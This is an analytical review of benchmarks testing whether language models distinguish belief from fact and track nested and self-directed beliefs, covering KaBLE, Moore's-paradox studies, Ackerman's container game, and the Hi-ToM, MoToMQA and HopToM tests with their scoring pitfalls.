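KaBLE's results come in two versions that are easy to mix up. The 2024 preprint covers 15 models. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 and reports older and newer models separately, starting the newer group with GPT-4o (May 2024). The project's online leaderboard describes the 24-model study but still lists the preprint's averages as its key findings.

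| Version | Models | False beliefs of "I" | False beliefs of James or Mary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint, 2024 | All 15 | 54.4% | 80.7% |
| Journal, 2025 | Newer models only | 62.6% | 95% |

The journal's figures for newer models come from Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*. The rows cover different sets of models, so the rise between them does not measure progress. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives a better comparison. Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. For third-person beliefs, the loss of accuracy was 1.6% for newer models and 15.5% for older ones. Newer models had almost stopped making the error about James and Mary, but they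 still often made it about the user.

The models probably did not misunderstand "I", since models of the same generation almost always took an unquoted "I" to mean the speaker. A more plausible cause is that training for accuracy and helpfulness encourages models to correct the user but does little to encourage correcting James. Thinking before answering did not reliably prevent the error. DeepSeek R1, which does so, scored over 90% on true first-person beliefs but 14.4% on false ones, while GPT-4o fell only from 98.2% to 64.4%.

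Dolan reports that adding "really" to the question, making it "Do I really believe that p?", lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. KaBLE accepts "undeterminable" as well as "yes" here, presumably because "really" can express doubt about whether the user is sincere. But people also ask "Do I really believe that?" when they have begun to doubt the claim itself, so a model may read the question as a request to check the claim.

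### Newer models and other wordings

In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim ran the "Do I believe" task on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, from 2026, acknowledged 94% of true beliefs but only 33% of false ones. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT-6 or current versions of Claude.

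They also replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed to −14 with "I seriously doubt". Fact-checking would produce this reversal. When someone doubts a false claim, a model that checks the claim would find the doubt justified and answer "yes", which happens to be right, but it would wrongly answer "no" when the claim is true.

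Ungrammatical questions may explain part of the variation. The template replaces "believe" with each expression, and if the researchers did this literally, some questions began "Do I am certain that". A test that compares wordings should at least keep all of them grammatical.

Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking causes the errors by adding a prompt instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. The table gives average accuracy on false claims.

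| Wording | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

All three instructions mention "the given question about the user's stated belief", so that reminder can't explain the large difference in results between requiring and forbidding a fact-check. Most of these models could acknowledge a false belief but by default often answered a different question. That is a milder fault than being unable to represent the user's belief, and a developer can reduce it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

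The size of the improvement is less certain, because the right answer to every question in this task is "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, and the instruction may have made some models more likely to do so. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for option A but not for the word "yes". Adding questions whose answer is "no" would settle whether this happened. A tester could create one from KaBLE's existing text "James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p" by asking whether Mary believes that p.

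### Acknowledging a belief and correcting it

An obvious objection is that users often benefit from correction. Someone who says "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" is probably better off hearing that it's a myth than hearing "Yes, you do believe that". Hardly anyone would also ask in earnest whether they believe what they just said they believe, so a model may reasonably respond as if the user wants to know whether the claim is true.

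This is a good reason not to treat every KaBLE error as a failure to understand the user. But a model can correct a belief without denying that the user holds it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School says a system should register what the speaker thinks and then, if appropriate, check the fact. KaBLE's multiple-choice format doesn't allow the answer "yes, but it's a myth", so it can't distinguish a model that would have said this from one that would simply have agreed.

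A model trained or prompted only to acknowledge beliefs may also leave false ones uncorrected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested models on 300 false premises and found that even models that reliably correct a premise when asked about it directly often leave it uncorrected in a routine task. The "Do I believe" question would not reveal this fault in a model that writes a poster about the unused 90% of the brain without noting that the claim is false.

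The simplest way to separate the two abilities is to ask both questions about the same false claim, in separate conversations.

| "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" | "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | The model keeps the belief and the fact apart |
| No | No | The model fact-checks in both cases |
| Yes | Yes | The model agrees with the user, or wrongly thinks p is true |
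| No | Yes | The model has probably misread a question |

If the model answers "yes" twice, asking "Is it true that p?" without mentioning anyone's belief will show whether it treats p as true. Nguyen and Salim used the paired questions to check an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer, and its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. On "Is it true that p?", its accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not just become more likely to answer "yes". The method made little difference to eight of the other models and made one slightly worse.

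For free-text replies, a tester can mark separately whether the reply correctly states what the user believes and whether it says that the claim is false. James Zou, KaBLE's senior author, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If Zou tells ChatGPT that he believes we use 10% of our brain and then asks what fraction "do I believe is being used", it asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth. That reply corrects the claim but doesn't state what Zou believes. "You said 10%, but that's a myth" would do both.

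The task should also give the model a clear reason either to report the user's false belief or to correct it. If the user asks, "List the beliefs I've mentioned, so that my biology tutor can go through them with me", the model should include the 10% claim, because the tutor needs an accurate list. If the user asks for a poster that teaches the claim to schoolchildren, the model should point out the mistake.

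### When James knows that Mary knows

Three of KaBLE's tasks begin "James knows that Mary knows that p" and ask whether p is true, whether Mary knows it, or whether James does. They rely on the fact that people can only know what is true, although they can believe something false. If James knows that Mary knows p, then Mary knows it and p is true. James can work this out too, although KaBLE also accepts "undeterminable" for the question about him.

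That leniency can change a score completely. For the question about James, the preprint's text gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0%, while its table, which accepts "undeterminable", gives 100%. The model probably chose "undeterminable" every time. Anyone who quotes a result from this task should therefore say which answers counted as right. Dolan reports that Gemini 2 Flash did well on the nested tasks while other models struggled, and that even correct answers came with inconsistent reasoning. Some answers relied on the fact that knowledge implies truth, while others dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

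If p is false, the opening sentence can't be true, because nobody can know something false. KaBLE has no correct answer for these cases. Only the cases where p is true can be scored, and a model can get all three questions right in those by checking that p is true and answering "yes". So these tasks can't detect the habit that shows up in the "Do I believe" question. Unlike the stories in the next section, they also contain nothing that a character could miss or misunderstand.

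Asking whether Carol knows where the meeting is becomes more useful when the question is applied to two similar sentences with different answers. "Carol knows that Ben knows that the meeting is in Room 2" implies that she does. "Carol knows that Ben knows where the meeting is" doesn't tell us, because she might have heard Ben say that he had the room number without hearing the number itself. Neither answer depends on whether the meeting is really in Room 2.

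### Saying something without believing it

KaBLE treats the truth of a claim and the speaker's belief in it as separate questions, but the two are connected in speech because people normally assert only what they believe. "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe it" is an ordinary sentence. Robin would sound absurd saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

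In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SpeakerMem-R1, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models on such sentences. Overall, the models accepted the paradoxical sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do.

The models also responded to context. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read aloud a sentence from a worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and add a comment. Robin reads it and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit the reader to it. The change of context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. It had much less effect on ordinary sentences.

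Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about what Robin believes. In separate prompts, each model rated what Robin would say in 12 situations, and which situation she was probably in when she said each sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. In one situation, Robin has inspection reports showing that a glass skywalk is safe but still doesn't believe it. Most models answered that she would call it unsafe and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when told that she had said this, they answered that she could be in that situation. The researchers conclude that the models were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning records.

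The recall of a rule seems well supported, but the mismatch is weaker evidence than it appears. A careful person could give the same pair of answers, because a listener who hears a very odd sentence has to explain it somehow, and the best explanation may be a situation in which people would still rarely say it.

For a tester, the worksheet is more useful than the paradox itself, which a model might recognise as a famous puzzle. If Robin tells a colleague "The side gate is closed", she presumably believes it. If she reads the same words aloud from a worksheet, we can't tell whether she believes them. Asking what Robin believes in each case tests whether a model separates saying from believing.

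### A game in which the model can be the one who doesn't know

The earlier tests in this section cover only other people's beliefs. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) describes a game that also tests whether a model notices what it doesn't know itself. The model is player A, with a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D.

1. The players are in a room with containers. They see every object that someone puts in or moves while they are there. A player who has left learns only who enters or leaves.
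2. At the end of the scenario, the game announces which player must name the contents of a particular container. A right answer earns that player's team one point.
3. Before the answer, the model can ask a player what a container holds, tell a player what it holds, or pass. Asking and telling cost half a point each, and passing is free.

There are four conditions. The table also gives the scores of two models that had to choose without thinking.

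| Condition | When to ask or tell | When to pass | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-knowledge | The model must answer but left while others stayed: ask B | The model has been there since the last object went in | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Teammate's knowledge | B must answer, but the contents changed after B left: tell B | B has been there throughout | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| True or false belief | B must answer, but the contents changed after B left: tell B | B has left but is still right about the contents | 98.3% | 60.0% |
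| Teammate or opponent | The model can get help from B or give it | Only an opponent could give the help or benefit from it | 78.0% | 54.0% |

In the last condition, lying to an opponent who must answer also counts as correct. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% in any condition.

Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers on 26 types of scenario, with ten variations of each. Ten people also played, and they did about equally well in all four conditions. They came from online channels about AI alignment, so they don't represent the general population. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and the tasks are possible.

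When they answered without thinking first, the best recent models matched the human players at keeping track of others, but none did much better than chance on self-knowledge. The table shows that progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 could identify when B had missed a change, but it often told B things that B already knew. In one scenario, B watched C put an orange in the bag and then left, and nobody touched the bag afterwards. Opus 4.6 told B about the orange anyway, which wasted half a point. When it could think first, it identified that B had seen the orange, and it passed.

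Ackerman also writes that, without thinking, models older than GPT-5 failed every task. The detailed results don't quite support this, since GPT-4o scored 90.0% on the teammate's knowledge, though only 63.3% on telling true beliefs from false ones.

### One scenario worked through

In the short self-knowledge scenario that Ackerman gives for GPT-5, the model and the other three players are in the room. C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves, and some time passes. The model is then told that it will be asked what is in the box.

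The last thing the model saw before leaving the room was the apple going in. B, C and D stayed behind, and any of them could then have replaced the apple. B is still in the room and, as a teammate, has no reason to lie, so the intended move is to ask B. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 passed, as if leaving the room had made no difference to what it knew. With thinking turned on, it reasoned that the others might have moved things after it left, and asked B.

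Passing is not obviously a mistake, however. A model that asks loses half a point but is then sure to earn one, for a net gain of 0.5. A model that passes and then answers "apple" earns a full point if the apple is still there, so passing gains more on average if the probability of that is above one half. The scenario doesn't give this probability. A model could account for the possibility of being wrong and still pass.

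Two of Ackerman's control experiments make this explanation less likely. In one, the model read the same scenarios but had to say whether it knew "for certain" what was in the container. A willingness to gamble should not affect the answers, yet six models averaged only 61.5%, with chance at 50%. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored 52.5%. The six models scored 95.0% when asked about B's knowledge.

In the other experiment, a list of what each player knew replaced the story. If a model had left the room, its list included what the container held at the time and the line "Things can happen while you are out of the room." Six of the seven models tested chose correctly every time on self-knowledge. They could follow the rules and were willing to pay for information, though the added line is a strong hint. They had struggled to recognise from the story that they had missed something.

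This second control didn't help most of the weakest models, which may have been unable to use the information even when they had it. One of them, GPT-4o Mini, also made an omniscient error. When Ackerman asked what B believed was in a container whose contents had changed while B was away, GPT-4o Mini was right only 16% of the time, and every wrong answer named the actual contents.

With thinking, the best models were almost perfect in all four conditions, and several recent ones matched the human players on self-knowledge. Ackerman found that models did better when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you", perhaps because "I" made it easier to reason from inside the game. This is only a correlation, and it had limits, since very frequent use of "I" went with reasoning in which a model repeatedly claimed to know the answer.

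The newest models in the study were from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 series, which newer ones have since replaced. Because thinking made a difference to the results, it still makes sense to test a model with the thinking setting it will have in use. An assistant that answers without thinking may overlook its own absence even if the same model would notice it when allowed to think.

A tester can adapt the game to the meeting example by giving the model Carol's role and only what Carol heard. She hears Dev announce Room 1 and leaves while Dev, Amy and Ben are still talking. A colleague then asks her where the meeting is. In a good reply, Carol says that it was in Room 1 when she left and offers to check with Dev. In the matched version, she stays until the call ends and can answer "Room 1". If the test uses points, the penalty for asking should be small. With a penalty of 0.1 instead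 of 0.5, answering without asking would give Carol a higher expected score only if she were more than 90% sure that the room hadn't changed.

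## Testing nested beliefs

On the call, Carol hears which room is final but is still wrong about where Ben thinks the meeting is. Most tests of such nested beliefs set the difficulty by order, the number of people in the question, but the results conflict. In one test, models' scores drop sharply at high orders, while in another GPT-4 outscores adults.

### Two tests that disagree

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on stories in which characters move objects between containers. Five characters enter a room together and leave one at a time, and each may move an object before leaving. In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about where an object is. Each story has five questions, ranging from where the object really is (zeroth order) to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (fourth order).

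The researchers counted an answer as right only if the model had also answered every lower-order question about the story correctly. Scores fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at order four. Scores under this rule can't rise with the order, so the rule accounts for some of the fall. But accuracy without this rule also dropped steeply. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its overall accuracy only from 58.1% to 59.9%.

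Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. Their test, MoToMQA, has seven handwritten stories about everyday situations, with true-or-false statements about what the characters think and feel. The table uses their numbering of the orders.

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
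| GPT-4 | 100% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 93% |
| People | 96% | 93% | 82% | 98% | 82% |

Both this preprint and the journal version (2026) conclude that GPT-4 outperforms adults at sixth order, but their statistical test showed no significant difference there. Adults did significantly better than GPT-4 at fifth order. Each percentage comes from only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. The section on scoring discusses this problem.

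The human figures don't describe a typical person either. More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and the researchers used the majority's verdict as the human answer. If 55% of people judged a statement correctly, the human answer counted as fully correct, so individuals probably did worse than the table suggests.

The two tests also differ in how they count orders. Street and colleagues count the respondent as well as the characters, whereas He and colleagues count only the characters. Under Street and colleagues' convention, "Amy thinks the meeting is in Room 3" is second order, because the respondent is thinking about what Amy thinks. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) note that most studies of adults include the respondent and most studies of children don't. Comparing results therefore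 requires checking which convention each study uses.

The results still conflict if we subtract one from Street's orders. GPT-4 scored 93% on Street's sixth order, which would become the fifth, but did badly on Hi-ToM's fourth order.

### Counting events instead of people

In October 2026, Shanshan You and colleagues offered a better explanation based on effective order, the number of events behind an answer. A tester can work out this number in three steps.

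1. Write the people in the question as a chain of length *k*, from the outermost to the innermost.
2. For each *j* from 1 to *k*, find the latest event that settles what the first *j* people in the chain believe. Call this event *s<sub>j</sub>*.
3. Count the different events in the list:

*r* = |{*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>k</sub>*}|

The vertical bars mean the number of distinct items, so *r* lies between 1 and *k*. A question has full effective order if *r* = *k*, meaning every layer depends on a different event.

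For example, "Which room does Amy think Ben thinks Carol expects?" has three layers.

| Part of the chain | Latest announcement that settles it | Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Amy thinks | The third, which Amy and Carol heard | Room 3 |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks | The second, the last that Amy and Ben heard together | Room 2 |
| What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol expects | The first, the only one that all three heard | Room 1 |

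The answer is Room 1, and *r* = 3. If all three people had heard every announcement together, the third announcement would determine the belief at every layer. The question would still name three people, but *r* would be 1 and the answer would be Room 3.

An event can determine what one person thinks another thinks without determining the reverse. If Amy secretly watched Ben hear an announcement, that would determine what Amy thinks Ben thinks, but not what Ben thinks Amy thinks. An announcement could also determine what Amy thinks Ben thinks if she believed he was listening when in fact he heard nothing.

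Some shortcuts still work on questions with a high effective order, so a tester should also work out what a model would answer if it simplified the question.

| What the model does | Its answer |
| --- | --- |
| Names the last room announced | Room 3 |
| Gives Amy's or Carol's own belief | Room 3 |
| Gives Ben's own belief | Room 2 |
| Stops after what Amy thinks Ben thinks | Room 2 |
| Leaves out Ben | Room 3 |
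| Leaves out Amy | Room 1 |

The item detects every simplification except the last. Ben and Carol heard only the first announcement together, so Ben thinks Carol expects Room 1, whatever Amy believes. A model that always names the first room would also answer correctly, without considering anyone's beliefs.

Two more announcements fix both problems:

| Dev names | Who hears it |
| --- | --- |
| Room 4 | Amy, Ben and Carol |
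| Room 1 | Amy, Ben and Carol |
| Room 5 | Ben and Carol |
| Room 2 | Amy and Ben |
| Room 3 | Amy and Carol |

The right answer is still Room 1, the last room that Amy knows all three heard. Now a model that leaves out Amy answers Room 5, and one that names the first room answers Room 4. The instructions should say that people assume nothing was announced while they were away.

### What the older tests measured

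One Hi-ToM story shows how easily a question with many nested beliefs can reduce to one with fewer. Five people are in a workshop with a pear. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves, then Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves, and then Isabella moves it to a red chest. We can ignore a false claim that Aiden later makes about the pear.

Suppose the question is where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is. Emma knows only what happened before she left, so her own move of the pear determines the answer at all four layers, and *r* = 1. If the question names the same people in reverse order, *r* rises to 3 rather than 4, because nobody moved the pear between Emma's departure and Charlotte's.

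A fourth-order question about such a scene needs four events only if it names the people in order from the last to leave to the first and the object moves between their departures. Hi-ToM chooses the people at random, and a random order of four people meets the first condition one time in 24, so questions that need four events must be rare.

You et al. checked the highest-order questions in Hi-ToM and two other tests by reconstructing the events from the programs that generated the stories. For ExploreToM, they included only questions about locations.

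| Test | Order | Questions | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToMi | 2nd | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2nd | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4th | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four events, and 89 need no more than two. Across Hi-ToM, 54% of the lost layers share an event with an outer layer, as in the question that starts with Emma. Another 33% are lost because nothing relevant happened between two departures, and the remaining 13% because a single statement settles several layers.

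A model could also answer many questions correctly by simplifying them. For 85% of the fourth-order questions and 66.7% of the second-order ones, the right answer matches either the answer for a shorter chain of beliefs or the object's real final location.

Hi-ToM therefore can't measure how well models distinguish four layers of belief, and the decline in its scores must have other causes. Longer wording, long stories and false claims may have contributed. The answer key also has faults, which the next section discusses.

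The audit also changes the meaning of Street's sixth order. MoToMQA counts every mental state in a statement, whether or not it is nested inside another. "Amy thinks that Ben is worried and that Carol wants to leave" contains three mental states, which makes it fourth order once the respondent is included, but the nesting is only two people deep. According to You and colleagues, the sixth-order statements nest three or four mental states and have an average effective order of 2.00. No statement in the test has an effective order above three.

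These figures are less certain than those for Hi-ToM, because MoToMQA has no record of events and a language model had to identify them. Still, some stories clearly make the task easier by stating the nested belief outright. They do so for ten of the 21 true statements with chains of at least three.

GPT-4's score of 93% shows that it could judge complicated sentences about characters' thoughts and feelings in new stories. The score doesn't show that GPT-4 could follow five or six separate layers, let alone do so better than adults. The human score on the same statements doesn't show that adults could follow that many layers either.

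Using real conversations doesn't solve this problem either. Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, wrote questions about recorded phone calls between two people. In one call, A asks whether B has stopped smoking, and B replies, "No. I am smoking." Both people hear this, so it settles what A believes and what B believes A believes. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the order of belief, at 65.5%, 62.5% and 62.1% for first to third order. That small decline is weak evidence about deeper reasoning if one reply often settles the answer at every order.

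### How well people follow nested beliefs

Psychologists had already encountered the same difficulty in the research behind MoToMQA. MoToMQA follows the format of the Imposing Memory Task, in which adults hear or read a story and then judge statements about the characters' beliefs. Researchers had used that task to argue that most adults can manage about five levels of belief, including their own. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) used a version of the task and a new false-belief task, and found that adolescents and young adults did worse at the third to fifth levels than at the first two.

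O'Grady and colleagues showed that 13 of the task's 50 questions about mental states consisted of several short chains joined together. One supposedly fourth-level statement described what Simon imagined about Betty's, Edward's and Jim's wishes. Each part involved only one person's thoughts about another.

They then made new stories and had 66 students choose which of two short videos fitted the story. The students were right about 90% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed up to seven levels of nesting, not counting their own perspective. This seemed to show that people find deep nesting easy.

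Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, disputed that conclusion. They found that people could answer more than half of the questions in O'Grady's study, and in a revised version of the older task, by following only part of the chain. For one nine-level statement, they listed 16 ways to stop early or start late, and 14 of them led to the right answer, "false".

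Their own stories give the characters more conflicting beliefs. In one, a child's drawing moves from place to place while different family members watch, and the question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. There are seven options, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. Participants could keep the story in view while answering.

| Fifth-level task | Correct answers |
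| --- | --- |
| Older stories | 80% |
| Revised stories, first study | 17% |
| Revised stories, second study, no help | 15% |
| Revised stories, second study, with help and a £10 bonus for all correct answers | 45% |

Story length is unlikely to explain the fall, because participants did no better than chance on the story about the drawing, which was roughly as long as the older ones. The revised stories don't block every shortcut, since following the chain for three or four steps also gives the right answer.

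The last row shows that many people can solve these questions under favourable conditions. Participants in that group were encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and they started with a question about one person and worked up to the fifth level. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell how much each one helped. Reports of a human baseline for a model test should therefore include the time, incentives and assistance that people had.

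### Building a test with separate layers

You and colleagues used the idea of effective order to build a new test, HopToM.

1. They decided who would witness each event and wrote the questions before writing any stories. The ten basic plots include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and people who arrive late.
2. They identified the event behind each layer of a question. If every layer had its own event, the question was "certified".
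3. They made ten versions of each plot with different names, objects and settings, and wrote each version as both a story and a dialogue. This produced 200 texts.
4. They gave each text five certified questions, from first to fifth order, and four control questions, from second to fifth. In the controls, layers share an event or the right answer is also the answer to a simpler question.

HopToM has 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. A control has as many nested people as the corresponding certified question, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of long wording from the effect of additional events. The comparison isn't perfect, because a control may also concern a different part of the story.

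The table shows accuracy on the certified questions without thinking. Models had to write the answer themselves instead of choosing from options.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
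| Average | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

These models did badly at fourth order, but accuracy didn't fall steadily. The average was nearly the same at second and third order and slightly higher at fifth than at fourth. The researchers suggest that the rise at fifth order occurs because each deeper layer of a certified question depends on an earlier event, so a model that names an early location has a good chance of being right. The three-room example has the same weakness, since its answer was the first room.

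When the models thought before answering, their average accuracy rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The 20.0% is therefore their result when they answer immediately, and shouldn't be taken as the limit of their ability. An assistant that thinks first could still be wrong about two times in five on questions this deep.

The answer format also matters, especially for Claude Opus 5.5. Its accuracy on certified and control questions about the stories rose from 34.0% to 92.4% when it had seven answer options. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy rose only from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%.

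You and colleagues point out that options can give hints and let a model eliminate wrong answers. That doesn't seem enough to explain Claude's result, because the wrong options can include the answers for shorter chains, and a model would need to follow the full chain to reject those. Claude may have worked through the problem more fully when it had to choose an option, and its free-text score probably understates what it can do. But leaving Claude out would raise the fourth-order average only to 21.3%, so the general result doesn't depend on Claude.

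The controls show how much shortcuts can inflate a score, but only when a model can use them. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on controls than on certified questions at second to fourth order. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller difference at fourth order, and the other three large models did badly on both kinds of question. A small gap can therefore mean that a model handles both kinds well or fails at both.

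Even certified questions can have an easy answer, one that matches the answer for a shorter chain, the first or last person's own belief, or the real situation. You et al. separated these questions from the rest. On second- to fifth-order questions, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen3 56% when there was such a match, and both scored 10% when there was none.

This check wouldn't have caught the problem in the three-room example. It covers chains that stop early, but not chains that leave out only the person at the start, and leaving out Amy this way gives Room 1. Wilson's method of shortening the chain from both ends is safer.

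We can't tell from HopToM's human pilot whether people would beat the models. Twenty people answered questions about three of the stories. On certified questions, they scored 58.3% at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They did much better on the fourth-order controls, scoring 41.7%.

The participants couldn't reread the stories, whereas the models had the full text, so memory may explain much of the human result. The participants also always saw the certified questions before the controls, so they had practice by the time they reached the easier questions. With only three stories, one badly worded question could considerably change the score at a given order, which may be why people did better at third order than at second. Wilson's studies are a better guide to what people can do, because their participants could consult the text.

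### Answering for a shorter chain

The most common error in HopToM is answering a simpler question than the one asked. In the three-room example, a model that answers "Room 2" gives what Amy thinks Ben thinks and leaves out Carol. He et al. had already noticed this error in 2023 and called it "insufficient reasoning depth". When they asked GPT-4 where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks a carrot is, it gave the place where Jack had last seen the carrot.

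They also compared GPT-4's answers across orders. 59.8% of its fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer about the same story, but the correct answers to the two questions matched in only 22.2% of cases, so GPT-4 repeated its first-order answer far too often.

On HopToM's certified fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's matched the answer for a shorter chain. This could partly be chance. If a story mentions six places and the three shorter chains lead to three different wrong ones, a model that picks a wrong place at random will match one of them 60% of the time. Qwen3's match rate alone is therefore weak evidence about how it reached its answers.

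For this reason, You and colleagues tested which parts of the story influenced the answers. They blocked the model's access to each paragraph in turn while it processed the question and wrote its answer, then measured how much less likely the original answer became. They reported the change in nats, a logarithmic unit. A drop of 12 nats makes an answer about 160,000 times less likely.

| Hidden paragraph | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
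| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers: settles the full chain | 16.7 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Right answers: settles a shorter chain | 0.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Shorter-chain errors: settles that shorter chain | 12.6 nats | 11.2 nats |
| Shorter-chain errors: settles the full chain | 0.01 nats | 0.13 nats |

The models' correct answers depended heavily on the event that settled the full question. When they mistakenly answered for a shorter chain, their answers depended on the event that settled that chain. The paragraph describing that event had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's errors of this kind and 90% of Qwen3's.

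Some of this effect is unavoidable, because hiding the paragraph that mentions a place usually makes a model less likely to name that place. The last row is more informative. Hiding the event the models should have used made almost no difference, so they don't seem to have weighed it and rejected it. The errors are better described as a failure to select the right evidence. This conclusion applies to two open-weight models that answered without thinking, and may not hold for the larger models.

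### Whether event records solve the problem

If a model struggles to select the right event, giving that job to a program may help. In HopTrace (You et al.), the model reads the story once and writes a record of each event, including what it conveyed, who witnessed it, who knew that others had witnessed it and whose belief changed. A program then searches the records for the latest event that settles each layer of the question.

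The table compares average accuracy on certified questions for the same four models. The two rows without thinking cover only the stories, not the dialogues.

| Method | 4th order | 5th order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step prompt, no thinking | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| HopTrace, no thinking | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Direct answer, thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| HopTrace, thinking | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The improvement suggests that the models often understood individual events but had trouble combining them into an answer. In one further experiment, the models applied the search rules to their own records, without the program. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as with the full method, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 29.2%, including controls. The two stronger models could apply the rules once they had the events in order, while the other two needed the program.

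In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the models' records with correct ones for 90 questions about the basic plots. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%, so all the remaining errors on those questions came from the records. Qwen3's records often left out that one person had watched another, or listed someone as present who wasn't. With HopTrace, Qwen3's accuracy on the whole test rose only from 25.3% to 38.7%, while Gemma's rose from 33.2% to 67.7%.

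The program uses the same rules that define the right answers, so it should score 100% whenever the records are correct. Models that answer directly have to infer some of those rules, such as how long a belief lasts, so part of HopTrace's advantage may come from having the rules spelled out. A fairer comparison would also give the rules to those models.

Soubki and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler system. They trained a model to record what each speaker believed and used fixed rules to answer the questions. The system scored about 71% at every order, compared with 62–66% for GPT-4, but it had the advantage of using the same rules that had produced the answer key. Two graduate students scored 85%, 80% and 75% at successive orders, but each order had only 20 questions, so each drop amounts to one question.

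The search has to consider the whole chain at each layer. Replacing it with a simpler search, which steps back through what each person witnessed, reduced HopTrace's accuracy by 39.9 percentage points. For example, in the five-room version of the call, the simpler search starts with Room 3, the last room Amy heard. It then goes back to Room 2, the last room Ben heard before Room 3, and ends at Room 5, the last room Carol heard before Room 2. This answer is wrong because Amy doesn't know that Ben and Carol heard about Room 5. Only a search for an event that covers all three people takes this into account.

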